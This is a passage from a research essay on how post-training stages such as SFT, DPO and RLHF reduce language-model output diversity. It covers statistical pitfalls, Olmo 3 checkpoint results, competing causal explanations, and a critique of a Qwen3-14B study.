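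Many systems also apply top-$p$ sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of $p$. With $p=0.9$, a tuned model that gives one token a 97% probability always picks that token. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens keeps 90 of them, and its entropy falls only from 6.64 to 6.49 bits. Researchers should switch this setting off unless the comparison is meant to reproduce a particular product.

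An API that returns only the most likely tokens creates a similar problem for entropy. Suppose it returns the top five, with these probabilities:

| | Top five probabilities | Missing probability | Entropy after rescaling | Possible true entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 20% | 2.1 bits | 2.8 to 5.7 bits |
| Tuned | 97%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 1% | 0.2 bits | 0.3 to 0.4 bits |

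Rescaling the visible probabilities to add up to 100% underestimates the base model's entropy by much more than the tuned model's. The last column assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and is calculated from two extreme cases, one with the missing probability concentrated on a few tokens, each no likelier than the fifth, and the other with it spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. Rescaling gives an entropy gap of 1.9 bits between the models, while the true gap is at least 2.4 bits.

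Researchers who cannot get the full distribution should report these limits or estimate the spread from repeated samples. A longer list of tokens also helps. Cheng and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the top 100 tokens, then checked that their findings held with the top 5,000.

### Why four model pairs are not enough

Researchers can't tell what post-training generally does from one pair of models, however carefully they measure it. They need enough pairs to distinguish a common effect from differences between model families.

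Mahapatra's conclusion that post-training does not worsen stylistic distortion is based on only four pairs of models. Even OLMo's thirteenfold increase in distortion was not significant (p = 0.26), largely because of one feature, headers. The tuned model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the reference text, which contained almost none, and this accounts for more than 80% of the total over the 24 features.

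A paired t-test over features cannot detect a change of this kind, however large it is. Suppose one feature rises by $X$ and the other 23 stay the same. The average change is $X/24$, and its standard error is also $X/24$, so

$$t=\frac{X/24}{X/24}=1$$

for any $X$. The p-value is then about 0.33, whether the model uses headers ten times or a thousand times as often as before. If Mahapatra used such a test, a p-value of 0.26 is about what one dominant feature would produce. Taking the logarithm of each ratio before averaging would keep headers from overwhelming the rest.

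Treating each model pair as one observation answers the general question more directly. Three of the four averages rose and one fell slightly. On a logarithmic scale, the typical change is an increase by a factor of 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 17. The data are therefore compatible with post-training halving the distortion, leaving it unchanged or multiplying it by 17. The effect is not statistically significant, but this does not show that post-training has no effect.

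Four pairs would rarely have produced a significant result anyway. If the true effect were a threefold increase and pairs varied as much as these do, a t-test would detect it only about 28% of the time. A sign test, which counts only increases and decreases, could never do so. Even if all four pairs moved in the same direction, the two-sided p-value would be

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4=0.125$$

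The test needs at least six pairs to produce a p-value below 0.05. With a t-test, about 11 pairs would be enough to detect a threefold increase 80% of the time.

More text from the same models would not solve this problem. Mahapatra already had 1,000 outputs per model, though from only 15 prompts, so the uncertainty comes mainly from how differently the four pairs behaved. Each tuned model also has to be built from the base model it is paired with. One of the four pairs combined the base version of Mistral 7B v0.3 with the tuned version of v0.2, so the difference includes whatever Mistral changed between the two releases. Pairs from one developer may also share data and training recipes, so two Llama pairs provide less independent evidence than one Llama pair and one from another company.

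## Finding which stage of training produced a difference

Even a fair comparison of a base model with its tuned version measures only the combined effect of the training stages between them. If the tuned model's answers are 60% less varied after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, one of those stages may have increased variety while the others reduced it.

Checkpoints saved between the stages let researchers measure each stage, but they do not separate a method from its data, because developers usually change both at once. Suppose a laboratory trains four models from the same base, using each of two methods on each of two datasets, and finds these losses of diversity (the numbers are invented):

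| | Narrow data | Broad data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 20% |
| RLHF | 60% | 45% |

RLHF reduces diversity more than SFT does on either dataset. But someone who had only the SFT model trained on the narrow data and the RLHF model trained on the broad data would compare a 50% loss with a 45% loss and conclude that RLHF reduces diversity slightly less. Released models rarely cover all four combinations of training method and dataset.

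To find which stage of training produced a difference, researchers can compare a developer's released checkpoints from stage to stage, or train models themselves and control what differs between them.

### Following Olmo 3 from stage to stage

The most detailed study of released checkpoints is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions of value. One of the models is the base, and the others belong to three lineages:

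- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT data contain about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

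Think and Instruct both went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after SFT. Every model generated 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning and measured semantic diversity as the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

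| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during SFT, before its training used any preferences or rewards. Reinforcement learning then slightly increased diversity in Think and slightly reduced it in Instruct. The final models kept almost the same share of the base model's diversity, so a researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have missed these differences.

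Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrow data caused the steep loss at SFT and that broader data shifted the sharpest drop to DPO. Their figures support the first claim better than the second, because Instruct also lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO, both on average and on nine of the 15 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it lost 73% at SFT and 4% at DPO. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it lost 8% at SFT and 48% at DPO. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. Any claim about which stage was responsible therefore has to specify the task.

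The choice of measure also affects the result. Over the whole of post-training, Think's responses to story prompts became more similar in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (a measure of this rose from 0.23 to 0.80).

#### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, which few people would consider a loss. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on only the correct answers, for six tasks that a program can check. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in variety among correct answers by the drop among all answers, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from less varied correct answers rather than fewer mistakes.

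| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
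| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |

On HumanEval, almost all of the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work. On IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows formatting instructions, nearly all of the loss remains after excluding failed answers. The study's text gives 38% as the share of the narrowing on MBPP that is real, but its own averages give about 62%, so the 38% is probably the share due to removed errors.

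These shares are also approximate because the models' correct-answer figures come from different sets of prompts. A prompt counts towards a model's figures only if that model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model solves fewer problems, so its set is smaller and probably easier.

Real narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. The effect of narrowing on stories is harder to judge, because both tuned models lost about 63% of their semantic diversity, yet a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

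#### Limits of the Olmo 3 comparison

The Allen Institute started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the two lineages are not independent. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on Instruct's own SFT data raised this to 62%. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of a 62% loss and a partial recovery.

This is good evidence that SFT has no fixed effect on diversity, since the same method first lowered it and then raised it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of broad data, because retraining a collapsed model may work differently from training a fresh one. The missing experiment is to run SFT on the Instruct data directly from the base model. The data are public, so an outside team with enough computing power could do this.

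Data and method also vary together at the DPO stage. DPO removed 11% of the diversity remaining in Think and 37% of the diversity remaining in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little effect on a model whose answers are already alike. But the Instruct preference data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models, which could have caused some of the difference.

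The 93% for RL-Zero is not a strong defence of reinforcement learning, because most of these models had not changed much. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model that still behaves like its base will keep the base's variety. One RL-Zero model trained on code did improve greatly, solving 66% of HumanEval problems against at most 18% for the base. Its overall diversity did not fall (0.439 against 0.411), but its diversity among correct programs was lower than the base's (0.071 against 0.123).

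To test whether Think's reasoning format caused the narrowing, the team also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that diversity never recovered, which is true for most tasks but not for summaries. The final model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 on summaries of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may be poor writing, but the format still appears to account for part of the loss on that task.

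All the models have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model, whose midtraining included instruction and reasoning data. The losses are therefore measured relative to a model that was already partly tuned.

#### A lineage with the opposite pattern

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports nearly the opposite of the Think result. It compares three mathematics models from successive stages of training. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT, and further training with reinforcement learning produced Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. SFT increased token-level diversity and the range of problems the model could solve in repeated attempts, while reinforcement learning made its answers less varied.

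Both SFT datasets contained reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so the teacher alone can't explain the disagreement. But the measurements differ considerably. Karouzos and colleagues discarded the reasoning and compared the meaning of final answers, which may be similar even when a model tries many routes to a solution. The models in the Qwen chain also came from three developers, each using its own data and settings. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* therefore shows that the Olmo 3 pattern is not universal, but it doesn't establish whether the method, the data or the measure caused the difference.

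### Training models for the comparison

Researchers who train the models themselves can choose what to hold constant. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* took this approach and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on token-level diversity and on the diversity of whole outputs.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a larger early experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They started with Meta's LLaMA 7B base model and trained it to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. The team then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and ran PPO from the SFT checkpoint, so this is RLHF in the narrow sense. In a third condition, the SFT model generated 16 summaries and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This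 condition uses the reward model without training the SFT model further, which helps separate the reward model's effect from that of PPO.

To measure diversity, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs at temperature 1 and compared wording, meaning and logical consistency. The RLHF model gave substantially less varied answers to the same input than the SFT model. Across different inputs, the reduction was smaller and appeared only on some measures. However, the RLHF model's performance held up better on inputs unlike the training data, such as news articles for the models trained on Reddit posts.

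The design supports the conclusion that adding this RLHF stage to this SFT model reduced diversity. It doesn't compare RLHF with an equal amount of further SFT, because the RLHF model received everything the SFT model had plus more training and a new source of human judgements. The main comparison also starts after SFT, so it doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the comparison on instruction following with models from another project, AlpacaFarm, whose SFT data came from text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, so the model labelled "SFT" had learned to imitate an RLHF model, a complication that also affects FeedME. If text-davinci-003's answers were already narrow, this comparison may understate the effect of RLHF. The summarisation experiment avoids the problem because people wrote its summaries.

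#### Three methods on the same questions

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, matched the data more closely. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of the six pairs of values, they trained a separate copy of the model towards each value, which gives 12 runs per model and method. SFT used the preferred answer as its target, while DPO and RLHF used the same answer as the winner of a comparison.

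SFT, DPO and RLHF all made models mostly take the side they were trained on when the prompt favoured neither. With SFT, models took that side on nearly all unseen questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In both DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger, so any claim about either method has to state the strength of the penalty.

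The damage was partly reversible. On most multiple-choice questions where a model no longer chose the other side's answer when told to, it also no longer recognised which answer expressed that side. Some of these models could still argue for the other side in their own words. A little more SFT on recognition questions raised the final Llama 3.1 models' ability to recognise and choose the requested answer from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained preference. A later training stage can therefore hide a loss of ability from anyone who sees only the final model.

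The experiment shows that one-sided data can produce a one-sided model through SFT, DPO or RLHF. Its results can't be used to rank the methods, because Dierking and colleagues ran SFT on three models but DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama 3.1, and they warn that training pressure has no common scale across methods. They also measured which view a model takes, not how varied its answers are. GPT-4.1 mini was already instruction-tuned, so the runs on it show the effect of additional tuning.

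### Algorithm, data or a tendency in the base model

Researchers disagree about why post-training narrows outputs. Some attribute it to the algorithm, some to the training data, and some to a tendency already in the base model that tuning only reveals.

#### The case for the algorithm

Reward optimisation can turn a small preference into near-certainty. Suppose that a base model gives two answers equal probability and labellers prefer one of them 55% of the time. In a reward model fitted to those choices, the scores differ by

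$$\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx 0.20$$

The KL coefficient in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues was 0.05. With that value, the best model under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

$$\exp(0.20/0.05)\approx 55$$

and gives it a probability of about 98%. SFT on answers written by the same population would aim for 55%. An algorithm can therefore create a collapse that isn't in its data, at least at the theoretical optimum.

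This also explains why the experiment by Dierking and colleagues found such similar results for all three methods. Its standard training data always favoured the same side. With such data, SFT pushes the model towards choosing that side 100% of the time, just as strong reward optimisation does, so the methods can differ only slightly. A test on questions with a 55/45 split would be more informative.

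Changing only the reinforcement-learning objective can also change output diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a novelty reward to ordinary RLHF. Compared with standard PPO, this increased diversity on the Reddit summaries by an average of 18% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 14% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

This explanation cannot account for all of the Olmo 3 results, because the largest loss in Think happened during SFT, which uses no reward. The results do not contradict Kirk and colleagues, though, because neither lineage contains RLHF in the narrow sense. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning rewards verifiably correct answers and has no KL penalty.

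#### The case for the data

The best evidence that the training data affects diversity comes from the two SFT stages in Olmo 3. Training on two teachers' reasoning cut diversity by 62 points, and further SFT on a broader mix restored 24 of them. A general property of SFT can't explain both the drop and the partial recovery.

Many researchers had accepted that SFT makes models memorise while reinforcement learning makes them generalise, which would also fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the apparent memorisation to training prompts that never varied. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning in the data, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can even generalise better when researchers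 mix the data carefully and allow it as many generated answers as reinforcement learning gets. Both results concern accuracy on new tasks rather than diversity, but they show how easily researchers can mistake a difference in data for a difference in method.

The data explanation does not easily account for the final diversity of the Olmo 3 models, because Think and Instruct used different data and still finished within four points of each other. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data determine when and how sharply diversity falls but not how low it ends up, and that a higher final level would probably require a different algorithm. However, two lineages that share an SFT checkpoint are weak evidence for a general lower limit.

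#### The case for a latent tendency

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn to converge on the same ideas during pretraining and that SFT brings this out. They first asked tuned models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were. The table gives the average cosine similarity after each stage. The last column gives the change at DPO as a share of the distance between answers that remained after SFT.

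| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Distance lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 15% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 13% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 33% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 32% |

Fortier and colleagues emphasise that answers were already very similar after SFT and describe the later increases in similarity as modest, but for the Tülu models, DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance. The table has no figure for the base models because they needed different prompts, so it can't show how much of the similarity existed before SFT.

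Their second experiment tests this more directly. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The added metaphors taught the model only the form "X is a Y". The resulting model still used some images much more often than others, and it most often described time as a river. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the metaphors.

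The team then added one metaphor for each topic. When they added the model's most common image, that image's share rose to 69%. When they added an unlikely food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not start using it, and its original most common image still appeared in 32% of the answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a tendency but not introduce one.

Their follow-up shows that this claim is too strong. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor once the training data contained it five to seven times, which is still under 1% of about a thousand examples. Think's SFT data contain 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teachers, so patterns in the teachers' writing would recur far more than seven times.

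The value experiments by Dierking and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim. Starting from the same model, the researchers could make either side of each of the six value pairs dominant, even where the model had leaned the other way. A single latent preference can't explain both outcomes. But both answers were reasonable, and the model could give either one before training. The two studies suggest that tuning easily changes which of several plausible answers a model favours, but needs more examples to establish an implausible one.

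In their third experiment, Fortier and colleagues changed only the prompt. Base models completed a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time" in many ways. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. A base model can therefore produce answers as uniform as a tuned model's without any change to its weights.

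This is the best evidence for a latent tendency, and it fits the random-number tests, in which base models already slightly preferred the number that tuned models chose most of the time. Yet the uniformity depended heavily on the prompt. In one test with time metaphors, when the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 99% of the answers compared time to a river or a thief. With less conventional examples, 29% did, and the other answers used 26 different images. The base model has learned both clichéd and varied continuations, and the context affects which it produces.

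A tendency in a base model also doesn't have to come from human writing. Olmo 3's midtraining data included text from several tuned models, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 was also trained on instruction data. Qwen3's quick convergence might come from other models' post-training. The experiments also cover only metaphors on five topics, and the SFT runs used a single base model.

#### How far the explanations fit together

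The evidence rules out any single cause for the narrower range of answers in tuned models. SFT can narrow the range without a reward, so reward optimisation can't be the only cause. RLHF can narrow it further after SFT, even when the human preferences behind it are mixed. How strongly a base model already favours an answer also affects how much training data it takes to make that answer dominant.

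Most plausibly, the base model makes some answers easier to reach than others, the data favour a few of them, and the algorithm affects how much a small advantage grows. Nobody has measured the relative size of these effects in one experiment, so a paper that attributes a loss of diversity mostly to one of them goes beyond the evidence unless its experiments held the others fixed.

### The smallest design that supports a claim about one method

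Suppose a researcher wants to test whether PPO reduces diversity more than SFT does. Comparing PPO with rejection sampling, which is SFT on a model's own best answers, makes it possible to use the same prompts and the same reward model for both. A minimal experiment would look like this:

1. Choose one starting checkpoint with a known training history, preferably one with public data, and measure its diversity.
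2. Train one copy with PPO and another with rejection sampling. Use the same prompts and reward model, and let both methods generate the same number of answers during training. The SFT copy should draw fresh answers in several rounds, so that it also learns from its current outputs.
3. Repeat both on a second dataset, with different prompts and a reward model fitted to different preferences. This fills all four cells of a table like the invented one above.
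4. Run each combination with at least three random seeds, which makes 12 runs in total.
5. Compare the models at the same average reward. An equal number of training steps is a poor basis, because a step of PPO and a step of SFT can change a model by very different amounts.
6. Measure diversity among all answers and among acceptable answers, with the same prompts and sampling settings throughout.

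If PPO produces less variety on both datasets, and the difference is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, the researcher can attribute it to PPO for this starting model and these settings. If the result changes with the dataset, the effect of the method depends on the data. In either case, the researcher would need a comparison with the starting checkpoint to show that PPO reduces variety compared with no further training. A claim about language models in general would require the same experiment on several model families.

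To find out whether broad data protect diversity during SFT, a researcher can train the same base model in two separate runs with the same method and prompts, using answers from one teacher in the first run and from several teachers in the second. Small experiments of this kind take little compute. Each of Fortier and colleagues' SFT runs on an 8-billion-parameter model took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

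## Stating conclusions when the training method is uncertain

Few researchers can train a dozen models to isolate the effect of one training method. Those who work with released checkpoints can still draw sound conclusions if they claim no more about the training than they know.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

Suppose a tuned model, T, gives less varied answers than a base model, B. A researcher could state this result in four ways, which the table lists from the weakest claim to the strongest.

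| Claim | Example | What the researcher must know about the training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint claim | T's answers are less varied than B's. | Nothing, beyond the exact identity of both models |
| Package claim | The developer's post-training made the answers less varied. | That T descends from B, and what kind of data B had already learned from |
| Method claim | DPO made T's answers less varied. | The stages in order, with checkpoints from before and after DPO, and a control for the data |
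| General claim | DPO makes models' answers less varied. | The same for several model families, datasets and training runs |

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues make a similar distinction in *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of Google's earlier language model BERT. They point out that a result from one checkpoint applies to that checkpoint but not necessarily to the procedure that produced it. To let others study the procedure, they released 25 BERT models with different random starting weights and data orders. A package claim has the same limit because it describes the developer's one training run. A second run of the same recipe might change the behaviour by a different amount.

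*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives a well-worded conclusion about post-training as a whole. It examines attention heads, small components of the network, that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten strongest of these heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model and 0.051 in the base model, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed. The study concludes that post-training amplified an existing mechanism, and it names no training method. Meta has described Llama 3.1's training in two different ways, and the conclusion holds under either.

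Comparing public base models with their tuned versions supports conclusions only about the whole training recipe, regardless of the number of pairs. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares ten such pairs and finds that the internal properties it measures rise in some and fall in others. The comparison cannot identify which part of a recipe caused a change, so the study adds controlled runs that use the same base model and data construction but vary SFT and reward optimisation separately.

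A claim about a training method should include the conditions of the experiment. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests whether models follow a supplied passage when it contradicts what they learned earlier. SFT on such conflicts made models follow the passage more often, by 6.2 percentage points over the base model but only 4.4 points over a matched SFT run without conflicts. The other 1.8 points therefore came from SFT in general. Reinforcement learning with GRPO helped little, but the study limits this finding to base models that rarely gave the passage's answer during training, which left little correct behaviour to reward. The experiment does not support the general claim that reinforcement learning does not help.

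### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Many general claims rest on a collection of released models that researchers have sorted by reported method. Some of the labels will be wrong. Let $p$ be the share of models labelled RLHF that really went through RLHF, and $q$ the share of models labelled SFT that really had only SFT. If the average loss of diversity is $\mu_R$ with RLHF and $\mu_S$ with SFT, the two labelled groups have these averages:

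$$\text{labelled RLHF: } p\,\mu_R+(1-p)\,\mu_S \qquad\quad \text{labelled SFT: } (1-q)\,\mu_R+q\,\mu_S$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{observed difference}=(p+q-1)\,(\mu_R-\mu_S)$$

With $p=0.8$ and $q=0.9$, the factor is 0.7, so a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7. The study also needs about twice as many models to detect it ($1/0.7^2\approx 2.04$). If $p+q=1$, the labels carry no information and the measured difference disappears. If the sum is below 1, the measured difference has the wrong sign.

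In Mahapatra's comparison of writing style, at least one of the two pairs labelled RLHF had no RLHF in the narrow sense, so $p$ is at most 0.5. Even if the labels on the other two pairs are correct, the study could on average have shown at most half of any real effect.

The formula assumes that, among models trained with the same method, those with wrong labels behave on average like those with correct ones. Statisticians call such labelling errors non-differential. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) cites a 1954 result that such errors in the treatment label bias an estimated total effect towards zero.

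The assumption fails when researchers infer the method from the behaviour, as many did with text-davinci-002. Suppose RLHF and SFT reduce diversity equally. Of eight RLHF models and ten SFT models, half of each group lose 60% of their diversity and half lose 20%, so both groups average a 40% loss. If researchers mistake two of the SFT models that lost 60% for RLHF models, the group labelled RLHF averages 44% and the group labelled SFT averages 35%, a 9-point difference caused entirely by the mislabelling.

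Errors related to behaviour can also reverse a real effect. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, study designs that compare how much two groups change over time. A comparison of the change from base to tuned model under two methods has the same form. If the groups would otherwise have changed alike, the estimate equals

$$p\,e_{\text{right}}-(1-q)\,e_{\text{wrong}}$$

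where $e_{\text{right}}$ is the average effect of RLHF in the RLHF models with correct labels, and $e_{\text{wrong}}$ is its average effect in those that researchers mistook for SFT models. Suppose that RLHF costs 2 extra points of diversity in the first group and 20 in the second. With the same $p$ and $q$ as before, the estimate is $0.8\times 2-0.1\times 20=-0.4$. RLHF would seem to protect diversity slightly, although it reduced diversity in both groups.

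Denteh and Kédagni recommend reporting the ordinary estimate together with bounds for a range of plausible error rates. If $p+q-1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the errors are unrelated to behaviour, an observed difference of 7 points corresponds to a true difference of 7.8 to 14 points.

### Inferring the method from behaviour or silence

If the developer has not named a method, researchers may try to infer it from the outputs. Bayes' rule shows how much they can learn this way:

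$$\frac{P(\text{RLHF}\mid\text{low entropy})}{P(\text{SFT only}\mid\text{low entropy})}=\frac{P(\text{RLHF})}{P(\text{SFT only})}\times\frac{P(\text{low entropy}\mid\text{RLHF})}{P(\text{low entropy}\mid\text{SFT only})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If SFT also often produces low entropy, the ratio is close to 1, and low entropy is only weak evidence about which training method was used.

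The Olmo 3 results allow a rough estimate of how strongly low entropy indicates RLHF, if semantic diversity stands in for entropy and "low" means less than half of the base model's value. Karouzos and colleagues tested two checkpoints straight after SFT, which had kept 38% and 62% of the base model's diversity. One of the two counts as low, which suggests a probability of about 0.5 under SFT, though two related checkpoints are very weak evidence. If we assume that RLHF produces low diversity in 90% of models, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. Low diversity then raises the probability that a model went through RLHF from 50% to 64%, or from 20% to 31% if only one in five comparable models did.

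Being more certain that RLHF reduces diversity would hardly help. Even if RLHF always produced low diversity, the likelihood ratio would only be 2. Raising confidence that a model was trained with RLHF from 50% to 95% requires a ratio of 19, so SFT would have to produce low diversity in no more than about 5% of models. Low diversity can also be evidence against some kinds of reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity, so within that family a steep loss suggests SFT.

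The same rule applies to a claim that nobody has contradicted. Suppose someone with inside knowledge would have a 10% chance of publicly correcting the claim if it were false. The likelihood ratio for silence is then $1/0.9\approx 1.1$, which raises a 50% belief in the claim to only 53%. If the developer's staff had read the claim and corrected 80% of such errors, the ratio would be $1/0.2=5$ and the belief would rise to 83%.

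*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between what the source wants people to believe and what it is allowed to say. Employees of AI companies often have to keep training details confidential, and a company may not mind if outsiders assume it used a better-known method. People who don't know how a model was trained cannot correct anyone, so their silence adds no evidence, however many of them there are. This is why janus learned little from dozens of conversations in which nobody objected.

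### Reworking a claim about Qwen3-14B

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a study of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, shows how a sound measurement can lead to a conclusion that goes too far. It examines methods that estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly. If a tuned model gives the same answer ten times, these methods detect no uncertainty, even when the answer is wrong.

Liu took the first 200 questions from TruthfulQA, sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1, and grouped answers that shared enough character pairs. Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned model averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned model. Both models ran at the same reduced precision, so that does not explain the gap.

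Liu describes the base model as "pre-trained only, no instruction-tuning or RLHF" and attributes the narrowing to alignment, which Liu defines as "instruction-tuning + RLHF". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) describes both models differently.

#### What the base model had learned

Alibaba used three kinds of Qwen2.5 model to write trillions of tokens of synthetic pretraining text, including textbooks, code, questions with answers, and instructions. The team also raised the share of synthetic data in a later pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens, but it gives no separate figure for instructions. "Pre-trained only" therefore correctly names the training stage, but it does not mean that the base model had never learned from instructions. The instruction data probably did not affect the direction of Liu's result, because the base model averaged 9.26 groups out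 of a possible 10 and so had hardly narrowed on this measure.

#### How Alibaba trained the tuned model

The error about post-training is more serious. Qwen describes four stages for its flagship models: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, SFT to combine reasoning with direct answers, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. The last stage uses, among other rewards, a reward model trained on human preferences, so the flagship models did go through RLHF in the narrow sense.

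Alibaba made Qwen3-14B and five other models by distillation, first offline, then on-policy with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. If these teachers were the finished models, as their names suggest, human preferences influenced Qwen3-14B indirectly. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" describes no RLHF on the 14B model itself.

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation can produce different results from the same checkpoint. Alibaba trained one checkpoint of its 8B Qwen model further with each method separately. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, the score rose from 55.0% to 67.6% with reinforcement learning and to 74.4% with distillation, which needed about a tenth of the computing time. Distillation also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. Alibaba takes this as a sign that distillation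 widens the range of solutions a model can find, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is one problem.

#### The suggestion that DPO was responsible

Liu acknowledges that no SFT-only checkpoint of Qwen3-14B is public, but suggests that DPO was probably the main cause because it had that effect in two other lineages. However, Qwen's report describes no DPO stage for the 14B model or its teachers.

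The other lineages do not clearly single out DPO either. In Zephyr, which descends from Mistral 7B, the average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so both stages removed about the same amount. In Tülu 3, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO looks more important in Zephyr if one counts only the questions on which all ten answers fell into one group. Of 200 questions, the number that did so rose from zero to three (1.5%) after SFT and to eight (4%) after DPO.

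Liu also tested tuned Llama and Mistral models, which produced 7.27 and 7.87 groups, but compared them with Qwen's base model instead of their own base models. Those figures support claims about the tuned checkpoints, but they do not measure what post-training changed in either model.

#### Answer length and the model's name

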